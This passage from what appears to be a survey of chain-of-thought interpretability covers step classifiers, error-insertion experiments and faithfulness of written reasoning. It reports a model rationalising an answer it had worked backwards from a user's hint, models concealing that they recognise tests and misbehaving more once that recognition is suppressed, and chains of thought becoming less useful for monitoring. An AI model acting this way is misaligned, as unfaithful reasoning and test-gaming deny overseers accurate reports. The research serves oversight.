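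*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a chain of thought, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, as a series of switches between recurring internal states. It finds that reasoning training makes the pattern of switches more differentiated. Transplanting these dynamics into models without such training improved their performance on hard problems. This is evidence that the states matter, but naming a state doesn't explain what condition makes the model leave it.

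### Recognising a deduction

Some steps recall a formula, some deduce a conclusion and others do arithmetic. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, asked whether a model's activations distinguish them. GPT-5 sorted passages from correct solutions into eight kinds of step, agreeing with the majority of human annotators 76% of the time on a sample. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognise the kind of step from the activations:

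| What the classifier received | AUC in Qwen3-8B | AUC in Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Words in the passage | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Activations | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Guessing would give 0.5. The kinds of step were easiest to separate in the middle layers, where even the same word had different activations in different kinds of step.

These representations correlate with reasoning. Classifiers given activations may have done better than those given only words partly because activations can reflect word order and earlier text, which the word-only classifiers ignored. Jeong and colleagues also found that blocking attention from the first token of a passage to the 30 tokens before it weakened the signal for the kind of step in that passage, so the signal depends on what came before. This doesn't show whether the model's next words depend on the signal, and the researchers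 describe their analysis as "primarily diagnostic".

Their results on mistakes are the most relevant to conditional reasoning. In solutions with wrong final answers, the classifier recognised steps that contained an error almost as well as steps that didn't (0.955 against 0.971). The errors included invalid logical steps. Because the signal is nearly as clear when a deduction fails, it can show that the model is attempting a deduction, but it can't be what makes the conclusion follow.

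### Putting errors into the text

Another approach is to edit the text a model has written and leave the network unchanged. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine open models had all solved. They interrupted each model's solution at one of five points, changed the text there, and let the model continue from there eight times.

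In one problem, the model had to find a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of the number had to give 12 less than nine times the original number. The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the condition in the problem.

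Most models recovered from nearly every change to their reasoning, including wrong steps, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia, but recovering could make their solutions much longer. An irrelevant paragraph lengthened QwQ-32B's solutions by 167% on average, compared with 18% for a false fact. Expressions of doubt became more frequent after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the solution so far kept its content but removed many of its expressions of doubt, and on the maths problems this harmed accuracy more consistently than inserting a falsehood did.

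Von Recum and colleagues call doubt a central recovery mechanism, but their evidence is about behaviour and doesn't locate a mechanism inside the models. Paraphrasing also affects more than doubt, so adding the word "Wait" after the change was a more direct test. On logic problems, this raised the share solved by 20.5 percentage points when an unrelated chain of thought had interrupted the early part of a solution, but by only about one point after a wrong step or a false fact.

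After altering the text, they also had a different model continue the reasoning. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 67% of the problems when it took over from QwQ-32B, hardly more than the 65% it solved with its own text. QwQ-32B solved 97% when it took over from the small model. Whose text it was made little difference to either model, so most of the ability to recover must be in the weights.

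Researchers could combine this experiment with Ward and colleagues' method by inserting a false fact and checking whether the backtracking direction grows stronger before the model writes "Wait". This would begin to connect the visible correction with the internal test that triggers it.

### Can the text stand in for the mechanism?

A chain of thought would fully explain an answer if it recorded everything that led to it. The depth limit gives some reason to trust the chain of thought when a problem needs more dependent steps than one pass can complete, because the model then has to put intermediate results into tokens. But the model may not use those tokens in the way a reader would interpret them, and the argument doesn't apply to anything the model can work out in one pass.

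For example, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, not the two parallel paths it had used. It gave that explanation after the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case where the misleading text came first. A user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, but internally it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would fit. The cosine is really about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. Someone who read only the text would have seen a calculation with a slightly inaccurate first step.

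*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) argues that this kind of rationalisation may be common. Its experiments varied whether a prompt showed the final answer, and the models relied much more on that answer than on the reasoning steps beside it. When they saw only the steps, they often failed to reach the right conclusion. But using an answer given in the prompt is different from already having the answer while writing a solution.

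Bogdan and colleagues' results suggest that the written steps often affect the answer. On their problems, replacing a single sentence could change which answer the model reached, so the answer was not fixed in advance. Past some point in a solution, the model gave the same answer in more than 98% of continuations, and the researchers left later sentences out of their analysis. The later steps in a chain of thought can therefore justify an answer that the earlier steps helped to find.

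Models can also search without words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason through a series of internal states instead of text. On multiple-choice questions, 32% of runs settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. Runs with a switch were also more accurate, but that alone doesn't prove that switching was the reason.

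Models that write out their reasoning may also be starting to rely on the text less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to the same post, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a stronger model can do in one forward pass what a weaker one had to write down, its text may reveal less about how it reached its answer, even when every sentence is true.

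One response is to translate the model's internal states into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse. In Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Even a correct description would only give the content of a state, without explaining how the model computed it.

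### From short proofs to research problems

The logic problems that researchers have traced take one or two steps, and in the best-studied case the circuit accounts for the first word of a short proof. By contrast, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report in *TheoPhysEval* that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically take a leading expert up to about a day each. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how quickly the debate has moved. Apple researchers called such reasoning an "illusion of thinking", and then in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open mathematical problem in one attempt.

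Results like these rule out the simplest skeptical explanation, that models only repeat solutions they have seen. The written reasoning in a correct proof is also valid, whatever produced it. But neither fact shows how the network chose the steps, or whether it used one general rule or many narrow ones to make each inference.

### Would small mechanisms add up?

Long reasoning reuses the same weights at every step, so explaining 4,000 tokens might not require 4,000 explanations. A head that finds the relevant rule at one step can do it again a thousand steps later. Hong and colleagues saw Gemma-2-9B reuse some of its heads later in a proof, and in Pan and colleagues' network, one small set of rules covers the whole search.

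Tools are also improving. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes a new version of its "Jacobian lens", a method for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In preliminary tests, it detected intermediate results in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. Cammarata, the most optimistic participant in the dispute over whether single neurons are readable, expects AI agents to run large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits. After changes to the architecture of InceptionV1, an older image model, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. This is encouraging for understanding the parts of a network, but an image model doesn't reason by writing out steps and reading them back.

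Small errors also add up. If an explanation correctly predicts what a model will do in 98% of sentences, and its errors are independent, it will get all 144 sentences of an average solution right only about 5% of the time. The model can backtrack to correct a mistake, but after one wrong prediction, the explanation describes a solution the model never wrote. Researchers can avoid this by using the real text up to each sentence to predict only the next one, but this explains the steps one at a time and may miss why the solution took the course it did. Bogdan and colleagues' results suggest that the course depends heavily on plans and doubts, which the circuits for short logic problems don't cover.

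### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that progress in their own work and other people's had disappointed them. Most existing methods struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. One reason is sampling, because each randomly chosen token can change the reasoning that follows. Another is self-repair, because when a model compensates for a removed part, the removal no longer shows what that part was doing.

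Nanda and colleagues now want researchers to choose a concrete problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it works. Their main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to misbehave 0% of the time, but it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of prompts, without needing to know how the model recognises a test.

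A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text. One of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems, and investigators need to explain these attacks soon. The team also continues some basic research, including work on describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

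These are decisions about priorities. Neither team has shown that complete explanations are impossible, and Nanda and colleagues still call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several". They want results within about ten years that help make advanced AI safe. Someone who mainly wants to know whether a network follows a general conditional rule would not learn this from subtracting a direction that changes its behaviour.

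One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and asks whether Newton or Darwin could have supplied one. The objection is a fair warning against judging all basic research by its immediate uses, but it doesn't help researchers choose which basic research to do. Nanda and colleagues would accept a project aimed only at understanding, as long as it makes predictions that could turn out to be false. Gao and colleagues made such a prediction when they said that long lists would defeat the bracket counter. A comparable test for a reasoning model would be to predict from its internal states, before it writes "Wait", which inserted errors it will catch.
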